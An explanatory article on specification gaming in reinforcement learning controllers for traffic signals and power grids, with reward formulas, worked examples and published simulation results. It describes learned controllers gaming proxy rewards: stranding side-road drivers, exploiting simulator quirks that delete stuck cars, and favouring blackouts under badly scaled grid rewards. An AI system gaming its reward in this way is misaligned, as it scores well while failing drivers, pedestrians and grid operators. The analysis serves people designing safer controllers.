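# Specification gaming in reinforcement learning for traffic and infrastructure control

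## How learned controllers for roads and power grids work, and what it means to game their reward

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions, guided by a number called the reward that it receives after each one. Researchers have used it for more than twenty years to train controllers for traffic signals, and more recently for power grids, cars and the cooling plants of buildings. Training optimizes only the reward, which usually captures only part of what drivers, grid operators and building managers want, so a controller can score well and still do the job badly. This is called specification gaming, also known as reward hacking or proxy gaming.

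### One junction as a learning problem

A learned controller, or agent, for the traffic signals at a crossroads works in steps. At each step it receives a state, a list of numbers describing the junction at that moment, such as how many cars are waiting in each lane and which phase is running. A phase is a set of non-conflicting movements that get green at the same time, such as the two opposing streams going straight ahead. If right turns need no signal, a crossroads has eight movements to control, and these pair up into eight phases (Wei, Zheng and colleagues, 2019, *A Survey on Traffic Signal Control Methods*). The state can describe traffic in more detail than a count of queues. *Back to Basics* (Kanis, Samson and colleagues, 2021) counts waiting and approaching cars separately and adds the approaching cars' average speed and distance, which makes 44 numbers for a junction with eight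 approaches and twelve phases.

The controller then picks an action. It may set the length of the current phase, divide up a cycle of fixed length, either keep the current phase or move to the next one in a set order, or switch to any phase. Many designers prefer a set order because drivers expect one, but Kanis and colleagues found that it considerably reduced their controller's performance.

After the action the traffic moves, a new state arrives, and with it a reward, for instance minus the number of cars in the queue. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which a trained controller picks an action from what it observes. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return from step $t$ onwards is

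$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{i=0}^{\infty} \gamma^i r_{t+i}$$

The return is the sum of all the rewards still to come, with each one counted a little less the later it arrives. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much less. *Unified Optimization of Traffic Signal and Lane Channelization for an Isolated Intersection* (2026) uses 0.99, following earlier signal studies, and at that setting a reward a hundred steps away counts a bit more than a third as much as an immediate one. Because the return includes future rewards, an immediate loss can be worthwhile. Changing the signal phase, for example, requires several seconds of yellow, during which queues grow, and the benefit comes only from the shorter queues that follow.

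The two main ways to find a good policy are value-based and policy-based methods. Value-based methods train a network to estimate the return from each action, and the controller takes the action with the highest estimate. The deep Q-network (DQN) is the usual value-based method for signals. Each update adds the reward received to the discounted best estimate for the next state, and moves the old estimate towards that sum. Policy-based methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjust the probabilities of the actions directly. Both kinds of method need exploration, which means trying actions that look worse by current estimates, because otherwise errors in those estimates could go uncorrected.

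### How signals run without learning

Traffic signals were in use long before learned controllers. The simplest follow a fixed-time plan, which lists when each light turns green and red within a repeating cycle. Engineers calculate the plan beforehand from average traffic flows, often with separate plans for the two rush hours. Hunt, Robertson and colleagues (1981), in *SCOOT*, put typical cycles at 40 to 120 seconds and said that the traffic counts behind the plans were frequently months or years out of date.

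Vehicle-actuated control times signals using detectors instead of a timetable. The US Federal Highway Administration's *Traffic Signal Timing Manual* describes the logic. A green lasts at least a minimum time, typically 7 to 15 seconds for through traffic on a major road with a speed limit of 40 mph or less. It then continues while cars keep arriving close together, and ends when a gap opens. If no gap opens and somebody is waiting on another approach, the green ends at a preset maximum. This maximum keeps drivers on the side street from waiting indefinitely, even if a broken detector reports an endless stream of cars on the main road. In semi-actuated control, only the side streets have detectors, and the signal stays green for the main road until one of them detects a car.

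SCOOT, which Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory began developing in 1973, coordinates traffic signals across whole districts. Detectors well upstream of each junction measure the flow, and a computer predicts the queue at every stop line and combines the queues into a performance index. The program then considers small timing changes and makes the ones its model predicts will help. Just before each change of lights, it decides whether to keep to the schedule or move the change earlier or later by at most a few seconds. Once a cycle, it considers shifting a junction's timings relative to its neighbours', and every few minutes it can lengthen or shorten the cycle for the district. Because each adjustment is small, a few bad decisions do little damage.

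Hunt and colleagues surveyed journeys through 62 signals in Glasgow and Coventry and concluded that SCOOT cut delay by about 12 per cent compared with up-to-date fixed-time plans. They expected a larger reduction compared with old plans. The percentage reported for a learned controller also depends on the plan it is compared with, and an improvement over an outdated plan may not mean much.

The other big adaptive system is SCATS, from Sydney, which is used at more than 65,000 intersections in 33 countries, according to Transport for NSW's *Who We Are*. Like SCOOT, it adjusts the green time for each phase, the length of the cycle, and the offset between neighbouring junctions. Detectors send their readings to the central computer at the end of every green period, according to Transport Victoria's *Signal coordination and automation*. PIARC's *Urban Traffic Control* explains that SCATS uses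 detectors at the stop line, whereas SCOOT needs them further up the road. NPTEL's *Traffic Signal Design*, an Indian engineering course, describes a fall-back mode in which SCATS uses stored time plans when the computer or the communications fail. A learned controller similarly needs a fallback controller, a conventional one that takes over when the learned one fails or staff switch it off.

### How grid operators keep lines within their limits

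Power grid operators must hold voltage within a safe range, match generation to demand, and keep every transmission line below its thermal limit, since an overloaded line heats up and sags towards the ground. The usual measure of line loading is the ratio of the flow to the limit, so a value above 1 is an overload. Operators cannot send power from a chosen generator to a chosen customer, because it spreads across the network according to physical laws. When a line goes out of service, its flow moves onto the others and may overload them in turn (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025, *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning*).

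For this reason operators worry about lines that are still working. Anderson, Kincic and colleagues (2024), in *Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies*, give the example of three lines between two substations, one out of service and the other two each at 70 per cent of their limit. An operator can quickly estimate that losing one of the two would load the other to 140 per cent. The control-room software, which solves the power flow, calculates about 135 per cent. At either load the last line would trip, and a blackout could follow. The N-1 standard requires the grid to stay secure after the failure of any single component. North American operators must assess reliability every 30 minutes and in practice do so about every five, checking a list of possible failures that can exceed 9,000 for a large region.

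When the study finds a problem, operators first try measures that cost nothing, such as switching lines in or out. They then turn to redispatch, which costs money and means instructing some power stations to produce more and others less. Load shedding, which means cutting off customers, is the last resort. British law recognises all three in the part of the transmission rules headed *Operational Security*.

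Most research on learned grid control concerns remedies that cost almost nothing, especially topology actions, which reroute power by changing how lines and equipment connect at a substation. But a single substation can have more than 65,000 configurations on the larger test grids in *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025). Human operators choose among them by experience, and no existing method can find the best one at scale. This is the main argument for trying reinforcement learning.

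### The reward and what it stands for

The true objective is what the people responsible for a system want from it, whether or not anyone can measure it. At a junction, they want short journeys and safe crossings, and no doubt some things nobody thought to write down, such as that no driver should wait an hour at a red light. Training requires a number at every step, so the designer supplies a proxy reward, which the controller is trained to maximise in place of the true objective.

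Even travel time, the obvious choice of reward, does not work well. Wei, Zheng and colleagues point out in *Recent Advances in Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* that a journey's duration depends on many signal decisions and is known too late to show which of them were good. Travel time is also hard to measure outside a simulator. Designers therefore use queue length, waiting time, throughput or a weighted mixture of measures, but Kanis and colleagues warn that maximising a mixture is not guaranteed to serve the goal.

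Reward misspecification is a mismatch between the proxy reward and the true objective, and probably every proxy has some. Specification gaming is behaviour that scores well on the proxy reward but fails the true objective. A mismatch can be harmless as long as no policy exploits it.

Discounting can make it optimal for a signal controller to leave a car waiting forever. Suppose the controller decides once a second, the reward is minus the number of stationary cars, and the discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.99. Traffic on the main road is continuous, and one car waits on the side street. Leaving it there forever incurs a penalty of one point a second, which discounting reduces to a total of 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100. Letting it out means stopping the main road, and if that holds ten cars for fifteen seconds, the discounted penalty is about 140. The policy with the highest return therefore never lets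 the car out, because the same calculation applies every second. Without discounting, the penalty for the wait would grow without limit and the car would eventually get a green light, so $\gamma$ is in effect part of the specification, even though it looks like a technical setting.

How much a controller can game its reward depends on the actions available to it as well as on the reward itself. SCOOT also minimises a proxy, an index of queues, but it can adjust the lights by only a few seconds at a time, within a cycle that gives every approach a turn. A learned policy that can pick any phase at any moment has far more opportunity for gaming.

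### Gaming and three other failures

Learned controllers also go wrong in ways that have nothing to do with gaming, and the remedies differ.

- **Specification gaming:** the signal strands the driver on the side street because doing so keeps the total queue short.
- **Poor training:** after too few practice runs the signal changes phase almost at random, and queues build up on every approach.
- **Distribution shift**, a difference between the conditions a controller was trained on and those it meets in use: a signal trained on weekday commuters goes on favouring the main road while a football crowd fills the side street.
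- **Unsafe exploration:** while learning at a live junction the signal tries out a two-second green, and a driver who had begun to pull away brakes and is hit from behind.

The reward record helps to tell these failures apart. A poorly trained controller scores badly on its own reward, whereas one that games the reward scores well under the conditions it trained for, and so looks successful to anyone who checks only the score. Under distribution shift, the controller did its intended job in training, and problems start when conditions change. Harm from exploration comes from the trials themselves, so it can happen even if the final policy is excellent. The distinction matters most when someone proposes more training, which is the right fix for a half-trained controller but can make gaming worse, as happened in simulation with cars merging onto a highway.

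One accident can of course have two causes, and the boundaries are not always sharp. Simulators blur one of them in particular.

### Training in simulators

A controller learning from scratch makes many bad decisions before it makes good ones, and no city will let it do that at a real junction, so nearly all training happens in simulation. In *Recent Advances*, Wei and colleagues tabulate 21 representative studies of signal control with deep reinforcement learning, with a simulator named for each. They also present freedom from unrealistic assumptions about traffic as the method's great advantage over older ones. That seems only half right when training happens in simulation, because the assumptions have moved from the engineer's formula into the simulator.

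Ten of the 21 studies used SUMO (Simulation of Urban Mobility), an open-source program that simulates individual vehicles moving through a road network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026) describes the usual loop. The controller connects to the running simulation through an interface called TraCI. It reads the traffic state, works out which signal changes the rules permit, picks one and applies it for a set time. At the end of each episode (one complete run), the training algorithm uses the stored states, actions and rewards to update the controller's neural networks. SUMO-RL, a widely used add-on, lets users supply their own state and reward functions, according to *VissimRL* (2026).

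For grids, the standard tool is Grid2Op, an open-source package from RTE, the French transmission operator. It simulates the grid in five-minute steps, so a typical month-long task in *RL2Grid* involves more than 8,000 decisions. A line that stays overloaded too long disconnects automatically. After switching a line or substation, the controller must wait before switching it again. The episode ends if any customer or generator is cut off from the network. The competition tasks that van der Sar and colleagues review leave out some of the real job. The software manages voltage and balances generation and load, and the basic rules do not require the grid to be N-1 secure, although later tasks add an opponent that disconnects lines.

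Engineers have long distrusted simulators. Hunt and colleagues relied heavily on them while building SCOOT, but cautioned that the results might not show how it would perform in the street, and sent out survey cars to check. Reinforcement learning adds to the risk from simulator errors, because a controller trains in the simulator for thousands of episodes, and training strengthens whatever behaviour raised the return there, whether or not it would work outside.

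Suppose a traffic simulator deletes any car that has been stuck for several minutes, to stop a jam from freezing the run. A controller can then raise its reward by holding a side street at red until the queued cars are deleted. On a real street the cars would still be there. Strictly, this is distribution shift, because the simulator and the street differ. But training led the controller to exploit that difference because doing so raised the reward, just as it would have led it to exploit a flaw in the reward function. Improving the reward function would not necessarily help.

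Breaker wear may be a real example of such a gap in power grids. Marchesini and colleagues treat topology actions as virtually free, while acknowledging that engineers disagree about how often equipment can switch without wearing out. Grid2Op's cooldowns are partly meant to prevent that wear. If they are too short for real breakers, training could favour a policy that keeps the lines within their limits but wears out the breakers.

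## Writing a reward for a traffic signal

Most rewards for traffic signals use queue length, waiting time, delay, average speed, throughput or pressure, or a weighted sum of several. The choice hardly matters in light traffic, when short queues, short waits and high speeds occur together, but in heavy traffic the measures conflict, and each one leaves out something that a controller can exploit. Most of the formulas below come from *Assessment of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning Traffic Signal Control* (Cabrejas Egea, Howell and colleagues, 2020), which compared them at a junction in Greater Manchester.

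### Queues, waiting and delay

Queue length is the most common choice:

$$r_t = -\sum_{l} q_{l,t}$$

Here $q_{l,t}$ is the number of stationary cars in lane $l$ at time $t$, which ordinary detectors in the road can measure. The sum doesn't include how long each car has been there, so a controller can exploit it by stranding a few cars on a quiet approach while keeping the busy approaches moving. Squaring the total penalizes long queues disproportionately but does little for a driver waiting alone. In *Large-scale Regional Traffic Signal Control Based on Single-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), such a wait incurs no penalty, because a road's queue is penalized only once it passes a threshold.

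Waiting time adds up seconds instead of cars:

$$r_t = -\sum_{v} \tau_{v,t}$$

If $\tau_{v,t}$ is the waiting that car $v$ has added since the last decision, the sum is the queue multiplied by the interval, so the controller has the same incentives as before. If it is the car's total wait so far, the penalty for a stranded car grows every second. In the earlier side-street example, the penalty was 100 points for stranding the car and about 140 for letting it out. With total waits, the penalties are 9,900 and about 1,100, so the controller lets the car out. This version still leaves out crawling cars. If the clock resets whenever a car moves, a controller can also keep the total down with greens just long enough to move the queue forward one car length.

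Many designers reward the change in waiting time, $r_t = W_t - W_{t+1}$, where $W_t$ is the total wait so far of all the cars now at the junction. *Vision-Based Density Estimation for Adaptive Traffic Control* (2026) uses it as a base and adds terms for fairness and coordination. The controller gets a positive number when things improve, which looks like a different goal, but the discounted return works out as

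$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (W_t - W_{t+1}) = W_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} W_t$$

No policy can alter $W_0$, so the best policy is the one that minimises the discounted total of $W$, as if the designer had penalised $W$ directly. Without discounting, in an episode of fixed length, all values of $W$ cancel except the first and last. A controller could then hold the side road at red until just before the end, then clear it, without lowering its total reward.

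Delay, or time lost, also counts slow driving:

$$r_t = -\sum_{v} \sum_{\text{steps}} \delta\left(1 - \frac{s_v}{s_{\max}}\right)$$

The inner sum runs over the simulator steps since the last decision, each $\delta$ seconds long. The car's speed is $s_v$, and $s_{\max}$ is the highest speed allowed. A car at half that speed loses half a second every second, and a stationary car loses a full second. A queue reward penalizes a stationary car by the same amount, so a controller can strand a lone driver under this reward too.

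### Speed, throughput and pressure

The average-speed reward is

$$r_t = \frac{1}{|V_t|}\sum_{v \in V_t} \frac{s_v}{s_{\max}}$$

where $V_t$ is the set of cars near the junction. A stationary car matters less the more cars are moving around it. With nineteen cars at the speed limit and one stopped on the side road, the reward is 0.95, and stopping the main road to let that one out would push it far lower for a while. A simulated highway merge in *Correlated Proxies* (2024) shows the extreme case, in which a car on the slip road stops for good so that everyone else can keep up speed.

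Throughput is the number of cars that have cleared the junction since the last decision. It does not count the cars that have yet to clear it, and the side-road example below shows the consequences.

Pressure compares the traffic entering a junction with the traffic leaving it. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *C2T*, give a common form:

$$r_t = -\sum_{i} \left(n_i^{\text{in}} - n_i^{\text{out}}\right)$$

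If $n_i^{\text{in}}$ and $n_i^{\text{out}}$ count the cars on the lanes into and out of the junction, cars standing just beyond the lights raise the reward, so a controller could gain by pushing traffic onto an exit that is already full. Chen and colleagues object that pressure also leaves out safety, comfort and steady flow. They warn that signals may flip back and forth and drivers may brake hard even as the average improves.

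### A side road that never gets a green

Suppose a main road always has a queue, which sends one car through every two seconds on green, and one car a minute arrives on a side road. Serving the side road takes 10 seconds of green and 10 seconds of lost time, when the lights are changing and nobody moves. Ten main-road cars could have gone through in the 20 seconds used to let one side-road car through.

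Letting more cars collect on the side road first does not change the answer. The side road also discharges one car every two seconds, so its green can at best match the main road's rate, and the lost time still reduces throughput by five cars. A controller that maximises throughput therefore never serves the side road, however long the queue there, and passes 1,800 cars an hour. One side-road green every five minutes would keep the longest wait to about five minutes and reduce throughput to 1,740 cars an hour, so the controller earns 3 per cent more reward by never serving the side road.

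Rewarding short queues does not help if the main road always has a queue. The total queue is the number of cars that have arrived minus the number that have left. The controller cannot affect arrivals, so the policy with the shortest total queue is again the one with the highest throughput.

A controller that minimises queues does serve the side road if the main road has just enough spare capacity to absorb one side-road green every ten minutes. Ten side-road cars need 20 seconds of green and 10 seconds of lost time. That leaves about fifteen extra cars on the main road, which clear over the next ten minutes. On average, seven or eight cars queue on the main road and about five on the side road, roughly twelve in all. Without a green, the side-road queue passes twelve within a quarter of an hour and keeps growing.

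This result depends on detectors that cover the whole queue. *DeCoR* (Poudel, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes sensors that cover 50 metres of road at a pedestrian crossing, enough for about seven queuing cars. With that range on the side road, the penalty for its queue stops rising at seven cars, however many are waiting. The total penalty is then seven points a second if the side road never gets a green. It is nearly twelve if the side road gets one every ten minutes, mostly from the main road, provided the sensors there cover the whole backlog. The side road therefore gets a permanent red again, this time because its sensors cover too little of the queue.

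Clipping a reward, or cutting off its extreme values, can do the same. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) clips its reward to keep training stable, so once congestion pushes the reward to its bound, further congestion adds no penalty. All traffic still gets a green light in that design because the phase order is fixed and each green lasts at most 60 seconds.

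A term for the longest individual wait changes the result. The reward that Poudel and colleagues start from in *DeCoR* multiplies the longest wait by the total queue:

$$r_t = -\left(\max_i \tau_i\right)\left(\sum_d q_d\right)$$

The car at the front of the side-road queue is always within range of the sensor, so its measured wait keeps growing even when the queue reading is stuck at seven. After an hour without a green, the penalty is 3,600 × 7, or 25,200, and still rising. With a green every ten minutes, it peaks at about 4,200 and falls after each green, so the controller serves the side road. With the new term, however, a faulty detector that reports a car where there is none would produce an ever-growing wait and make the controller favour an empty street. Engineers can instead leave the reward unchanged and set a maximum red time.

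### The Greater Manchester comparison

Cabrejas Egea and colleagues tested these rewards, except pressure, under realistic conditions. They simulated a four-arm junction in SUMO and calibrated the traffic with three and a half months of sensor data. The controller, a deep Q-network, received only data that the four sensors on site could supply. It chose between a green for the main road and a green for the side roads, subject to minimum green times and safe changeovers. It could extend a green by 0.6 seconds at a time, any number of times.

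For each reward they trained ten controllers, kept the best, and tested it 100 times at each of three levels of demand. The middle level was about as much traffic as the junction could handle, and the high level was slightly more. The score was the average time that cars stood still, in seconds:

| Reward or method | 1,714 cars an hour | 2,117 cars an hour | 2,400 cars an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
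| Average speed, adjusted for demand | 6.1 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Average speed | 6.2 | 8.6 | 15.0 |
| Queue length | 6.6 | 9.0 | 16.2 |
| Delay | 6.8 | 9.2 | 15.8 |
| Waiting time | 6.6 | 11.9 | 26.3 |
| Change in delay | 8.3 | 13.5 | 22.5 |
| Change in waiting time | 7.2 | 16.6 | 29.2 |
| Throughput | 28.0 | 51.2 | 55.7 |
| Longest queue first (no learning) | 6.3 | 9.5 | 21.3 |
| Vehicle-actuated (no learning) | 8.7 | 14.8 | 27.9 |

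The controller rewarded for throughput did worst by far. At low demand, cars waited more than three times as long as under ordinary vehicle-actuated control. One would expect such waits if the controller rarely gave the side roads a green light, but Cabrejas Egea and colleagues do not describe what it did.

A reward can apparently match the objective closely and still be a poor one to train on. The controllers were scored on waiting time, but those trained on waiting time did much worse than those trained on speed. Cabrejas Egea and colleagues suggest two reasons. Waiting times are harder to learn from because they carry over from earlier steps, while queues and speeds describe only the present. Waiting time also leaves out cars that creep forward in heavy traffic.

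The two rewards based on change were among the worst, though seven earlier studies had used them. *Momentum Based Reward Design for Low Emission Traffic Signal Control* (Mundane, Manoharan and Singh, 2026) reports the opposite at a simulated two-phase junction, where the average wait was 4.4 seconds for a controller trained on the change in waiting time and 320 seconds for one trained on waiting time itself. By the algebra above, penalising a total and rewarding its decrease have the same best policy, so most of the difference in both studies probably comes from how well training went. The 320-second controller did badly on the quantity it was trained to reduce, which points to poor training rather than gaming.

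That controller was the worst in the study, but anyone who checked travel time alone would have picked it, because its average of 22.6 seconds was the shortest of all the methods tested. It let through only 381 cars, against 656 for the controller trained on change. Presumably the average covers only cars that finished their trip, and most of the drivers the controller delayed never did.

I would not assume the Manchester ranking holds in general. Keeping only the best of ten runs makes a reward that trains unreliably look better than it is. The discount factor was 0.8, so a reward ten decisions away counted for about a tenth as much as an immediate one, and ten decisions take only six seconds while the controller is extending a green. The score was an average over all cars, so even the winning controller may have made a few drivers wait a long time.

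### Simple rewards and weighted sums

A year before the Manchester study, Zheng, Zang and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnosing Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control*, made the case for queue length on its own. Their argument comes from transport theory. Every second that a car waits adds one to the queue during that second, so the queue summed over time equals the total waiting of all the cars. Dividing by the number of cars and adding the time an unobstructed trip would take gives the average travel time:

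$$\bar{T} = \frac{H\,\bar{q}}{N} + \frac{L}{\mu}$$

Here $H$ is the time from the first car's arrival to the last car's departure, $\bar{q}$ the average total queue, $N$ the number of cars, $L$ the length of the road and $\mu$ the speed of free traffic. Minimising the queue therefore minimises average travel time. The proof assumes no discounting. It also assumes that every car eventually gets through, which excludes the case where a driver is stranded.

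In simulations based on traffic data from three cities, their controller had the shortest travel times at all twelve junctions. At one junction in Los Angeles, its average was 42 seconds, compared with 90 for IntelliLight, an earlier controller with a more complicated reward. The new controller also received a simpler description of the traffic, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. A separate test with steady traffic varied only the reward. A reward based on queue length alone gave an average travel time of 31.7 seconds, compared with 105.6 for delay alone and 40.0 for both together.

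Zheng and colleagues were arguing against weighted sums, which have the form

$$r_t = -\left(w_1 x_{1,t} + w_2 x_{2,t} + \dots\right)$$

where each $x$ is a measure such as queue length or the number of signal changes. They found that small differences in the weights could produce very different results, and that no principle said which weights to choose. The measures come in different units, so each weight is in effect an exchange rate, for example between seconds of waiting and cars in a queue. Any exchange rate of this kind lets a large enough saving for the main road pay for any wait on the side road.

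Researchers often set the weights for reasons unrelated to what people want from the junction. *A Distributionally Robust Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Intelligent Intersection Control* (2026) adds waiting time to queue length so that a few vehicles do not wait indefinitely, with a weight chosen to put seconds and vehicle counts on a similar scale. On an irregular road network, it weakens this protection by relying mainly on queue length, because waiting times can make the reward too variable for stable training.

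The usual alternative is trial and error. To weight throughput against carbon emissions, Zhao, Cahill and Dusparic (2026), in *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control*, trained controllers with nine different weights, compared the simulated traffic on several measures, and chose 0.7 for throughput. They made the real judgement about the trade-off when they looked at the results. A designer who only wants to shorten travel time can at least tune the weights against travel time, but there is no comparable measure for deciding how many seconds of drivers' time a pedestrian's second is worth. That is a political question, and a city council has a better claim to answer it than whoever wrote the training code.

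### Pedestrians, passengers and long waits

Most of this research leaves out pedestrians. In *Human-Centric Traffic Signal Control for Equity*, Zhang, Nassir and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 recent papers on controlling several junctions with deep reinforcement learning, and only two had a reward that counted pedestrians or other modes of transport. About a quarter based the reward only on the queue of vehicles. The Manchester study dropped the junction's pedestrian phase. A reward that ignores pedestrians gives the controller no incentive to give them a green, and if the controller can skip their phase, doing so will usually raise the score.

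Zhang and colleagues count people instead of vehicles. Their reward is minus the number of people currently held up on foot, in cars or on buses, with each person weighted equally. They tested it in a simulation of three junctions on a street in Melbourne. With this reward, the average delay in off-peak traffic was 98 seconds per vehicle and the average wait was 77 seconds per pedestrian. Under a rival controller, CMRM, pedestrians waited only 46 seconds on average, but the average vehicle delay was 156 seconds.

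Weighting each person equally does not produce equal waits. Near saturation, Zhang and colleagues' controller kept pedestrians waiting 63 seconds on average. A variant with a simpler learning algorithm kept them waiting 267 seconds, yet its total of people delayed was only about 9 per cent higher. Vehicle users greatly outnumbered pedestrians, so the fourfold increase in pedestrian waiting time had little effect on the total. Like queue length, the total also rises by the same amount whether one person is held up for ten minutes or 600 people are held up for a second each.

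Long waits can also cause accidents that none of the rewards above would count, because people often see the waits as unfair and go through on red (*FairSCOSCA*, 2026). The paper lists several earlier attempts to put fairness into the reward, including penalties on the longest delay and on the variation in waiting times.

Another approach is to penalise unequal queues. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Large-Scale Mixed Traffic Control* (2025) did this for robot vehicles that decide when to enter a junction, and the longest wait fell by up to 63 per cent against a baseline, with no loss of overall efficiency. But waits can differ greatly even when queues are equal, because the average wait is the length of the queue divided by the rate at which cars arrive. If five cars queue on each road, a driver on a main road with a car every two seconds waits ten seconds, and one on a side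 road with a car every minute waits five minutes.

The most direct remedy is to penalise the longest wait steeply. Poudel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Pedestrian and Vehicle Traffic Optimization in Urban Environments using Reinforcement Learning*, did so for both drivers and pedestrians at eight signals on a university campus in North Carolina. For pedestrians at a single crossing, the reward contains the term

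$$-\exp\left(\frac{N \cdot W}{10}\right)$$

where $N$ is the number of people waiting and $W$ the longest wait in seconds. With twice the normal traffic, the average wait in simulation fell from 42.6 to 20.5 seconds for vehicles and from 6.0 to 2.0 seconds for pedestrians, compared with fixed-time signals. Pedestrians did about as well at crossings with no signals at all.

The researchers chose the constant 10 by experiment, and they clip the whole reward at −100,000. With these values, one pedestrian reaches the limit after waiting about 115 seconds, and ten pedestrians reach it in under twelve. After that, the controller still gains by ending the wait, but until it can, further harm at any of the eight signals does not lower the reward.

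In the later *DeCoR* study, Poudel and colleagues tested the steeper penalty by training two controllers with the crossings in fixed positions, one on the product of longest wait and queue and the other on an exponential version of it. The exponential penalty cut the longest wait by 32 per cent for vehicles and 18 per cent for pedestrians. It also cut total waiting by 55 per cent for vehicles and 15 per cent for pedestrians, so in this case there was no trade-off between shortening the longest waits and reducing waiting overall.

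Mundane and colleagues rewarded average speed, because steady traffic should burn less fuel than stop-and-start traffic. Total carbon dioxide was 12 per cent lower than with the reward for change in waiting time, but the average wait rose from 4.4 to 16.7 seconds. The emissions reduction is uncertain because each reward had only three training runs and the results varied widely. In a second version, they multiplied each vehicle's speed by its mass so that the signal would avoid stopping heavy vehicles. A bus then counts sixty times as much as a motorcycle at the same speed, even when it is empty, so the signal could easily leave a motorcyclist stranded on a side road.

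### Rewards from language models

Several recent projects hand part of the job to a large language model. Zhao and colleagues used one as a judge. It read written descriptions of two short stretches of simulated traffic, together with a statement of the goal, and chose the better one or declined to choose. A neural network then learned a reward $r$ that reproduced the choices, on the assumption that

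$$P(\text{1 preferred to 2}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two stretches and $\beta$ sets how sharply a difference in reward affects the choice. The labels for one training run cost 10 to 20 US cents, and the model declined to choose in 44 per cent of cases. The resulting controller had competitive throughput but emitted about 65 grams of carbon a second, against 60 for the hand-weighted sum.

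The wording of the goal acted as a weight. When traffic was equal from every direction, an instruction to prioritise the north-south road because of buses gave it 58 per cent of the throughput, while an instruction to ensure high throughput there because of possible emergency vehicles gave it 77 per cent. A council can debate plain language more easily than a coefficient of 0.7, but nobody could have predicted those percentages from the wording. The published example of a description lists traffic density, queues, cars passed and carbon emitted. It omits how long any one driver has waited, so a judge relying on it cannot penalise a long wait.

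Chen and colleagues give the model more detailed descriptions, which include hard braking, the risk of running a red light, and time to collision (how soon two vehicles would hit each other if neither changed course). They add the learned reward to a conventional one, but switch it off and apply a penalty whenever those safety measures are poor. In simulations of Jinan, Hangzhou and New York, travel times fell and the safety measures improved. The learned reward is still a proxy, and a controller could in principle exploit what the model overlooks, just as it would with a formula.

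A more cautious design lets the model set only the weights. In *MAESTRO* (Wu, 2025), a language model fills in the weights for delay, queue length and signal changes in reward templates written and checked beforehand. If three attempts in a row fail the automatic checks, training goes back to the ordinary reward. Across four training runs on a 16-junction network in Hangzhou, this made the results more consistent, but not the best. In the one run with detailed traffic figures, average delay was 378 seconds with the model's weights and 341 seconds in a version where the model designed only the practice traffic. The checks cover whether the code is valid and safe to run, not whether the weights suit the people at the junction.

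Language models can also write the whole reward. *Large language model-enhanced reinforcement learning for generic bus holding control strategies* uses one to write a reward for deciding how long buses should wait at stops. The model drafts the reward and revises it using training and test results. A filter discards versions that do not work, but somebody still has to define what counts as working. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) likewise notes that Eureka, a leading system of this kind, can refine a reward but must be given a definition of good performance.

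## Writing a reward for a power grid

A power grid simulation ends at a blackout, so the controller stops collecting penalties. If the reward is badly scaled, causing a blackout can therefore earn the best available score. This differs from traffic signal control, where penalties continue however badly the controller performs. Most rewards for grid control combine survival time, spare line capacity and operating cost, and some also include the distance from the grid's original topology. Nearly all the evidence about these rewards comes from simulation, especially the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions and RL2Grid, a benchmark that Marchesini and colleagues published in 2025.

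### The control task

The French operator RTE launched the competitions in 2019, and since 2020 entrants have trained their controllers in its simulator, Grid2Op. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 round, in which an episode lasted a week, or 2,016 five-minute steps. The controller could choose from more than 70,000 topology actions or change the output of power stations. In one of the two tracks, an opponent disconnected heavily loaded lines at random times.

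A line disconnects after three consecutive steps above its limit. *HUGO* (Lehna, Holzhüter and colleagues, 2024) notes that an episode ends if there is a blackout or if the software cannot solve the power flow, which sometimes happens when the grid is far from its original topology.

Entrants wrote their own rewards for training, but the organisers ranked everyone on a common score. An immediate blackout scored −100, matching a controller that does nothing scored 0, and finishing the week scored 80. Controllers that finished the week could earn up to 20 more points by cutting operating costs.

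RL2Grid extends the episode to a month. It has 39 tasks on seven grids. The controller can change only the topology in 32 of them and only generation in the other seven. The easiest topology tasks have 50 actions, and the hardest have more than 73,000.

### What each term stands for

Lerousseau (2018), in *Design and implementation of an environment*, built the software for the first competition and gave it a reward with four parts. They covered the load on the lines, customers cut off, the cost of actions, and the distance from a reference topology. Later rewards mostly use the same ingredients, and each corresponds to something operators want:

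| Reward term | Operator's goal | What the term leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Survival time | Customers keep their supply | Whether the grid could withstand one more failure |
| Spare line capacity | Lines stay cool, with room for a sudden change in flow | Which lines matter most if another one fails |
| Operating cost | Low payments to power stations and low energy losses | Wear on breakers |
| Distance from the original topology | A familiar layout that staff can restore | Unusual layouts that are safer |

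RL2Grid uses the first three:

$$R = \alpha R_{\text{survive}} + \beta R_{\text{overload}} + \eta R_{\text{cost}}$$

The survival term lies between 0 and 1, the overload term between −1 and 1, and the cost term between −1 and 0. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\eta$ therefore determine whether an expensive step can score below zero. Marchesini and colleagues also measure how far the controller has moved the grid from its original topology, but do not reward the controller for staying close to that topology.

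The 2025 survey by van der Sar and colleagues lists the rewards that competition teams used, which differ a good deal. The team that came third in both tracks in 2020 weighted overloads at 200, costs at 30, distance from the reference topology at 20 and spare capacity at 3.

### How rewards score an overload

One of the commonest rewards is the margin reward, which comes with Grid2Op. If $\rho_e$ is the load on line $e$ divided by its limit, the reward simplifies to

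$$r_t = \sum_e \left(1 - \min(1, \rho_e)^2\right)$$

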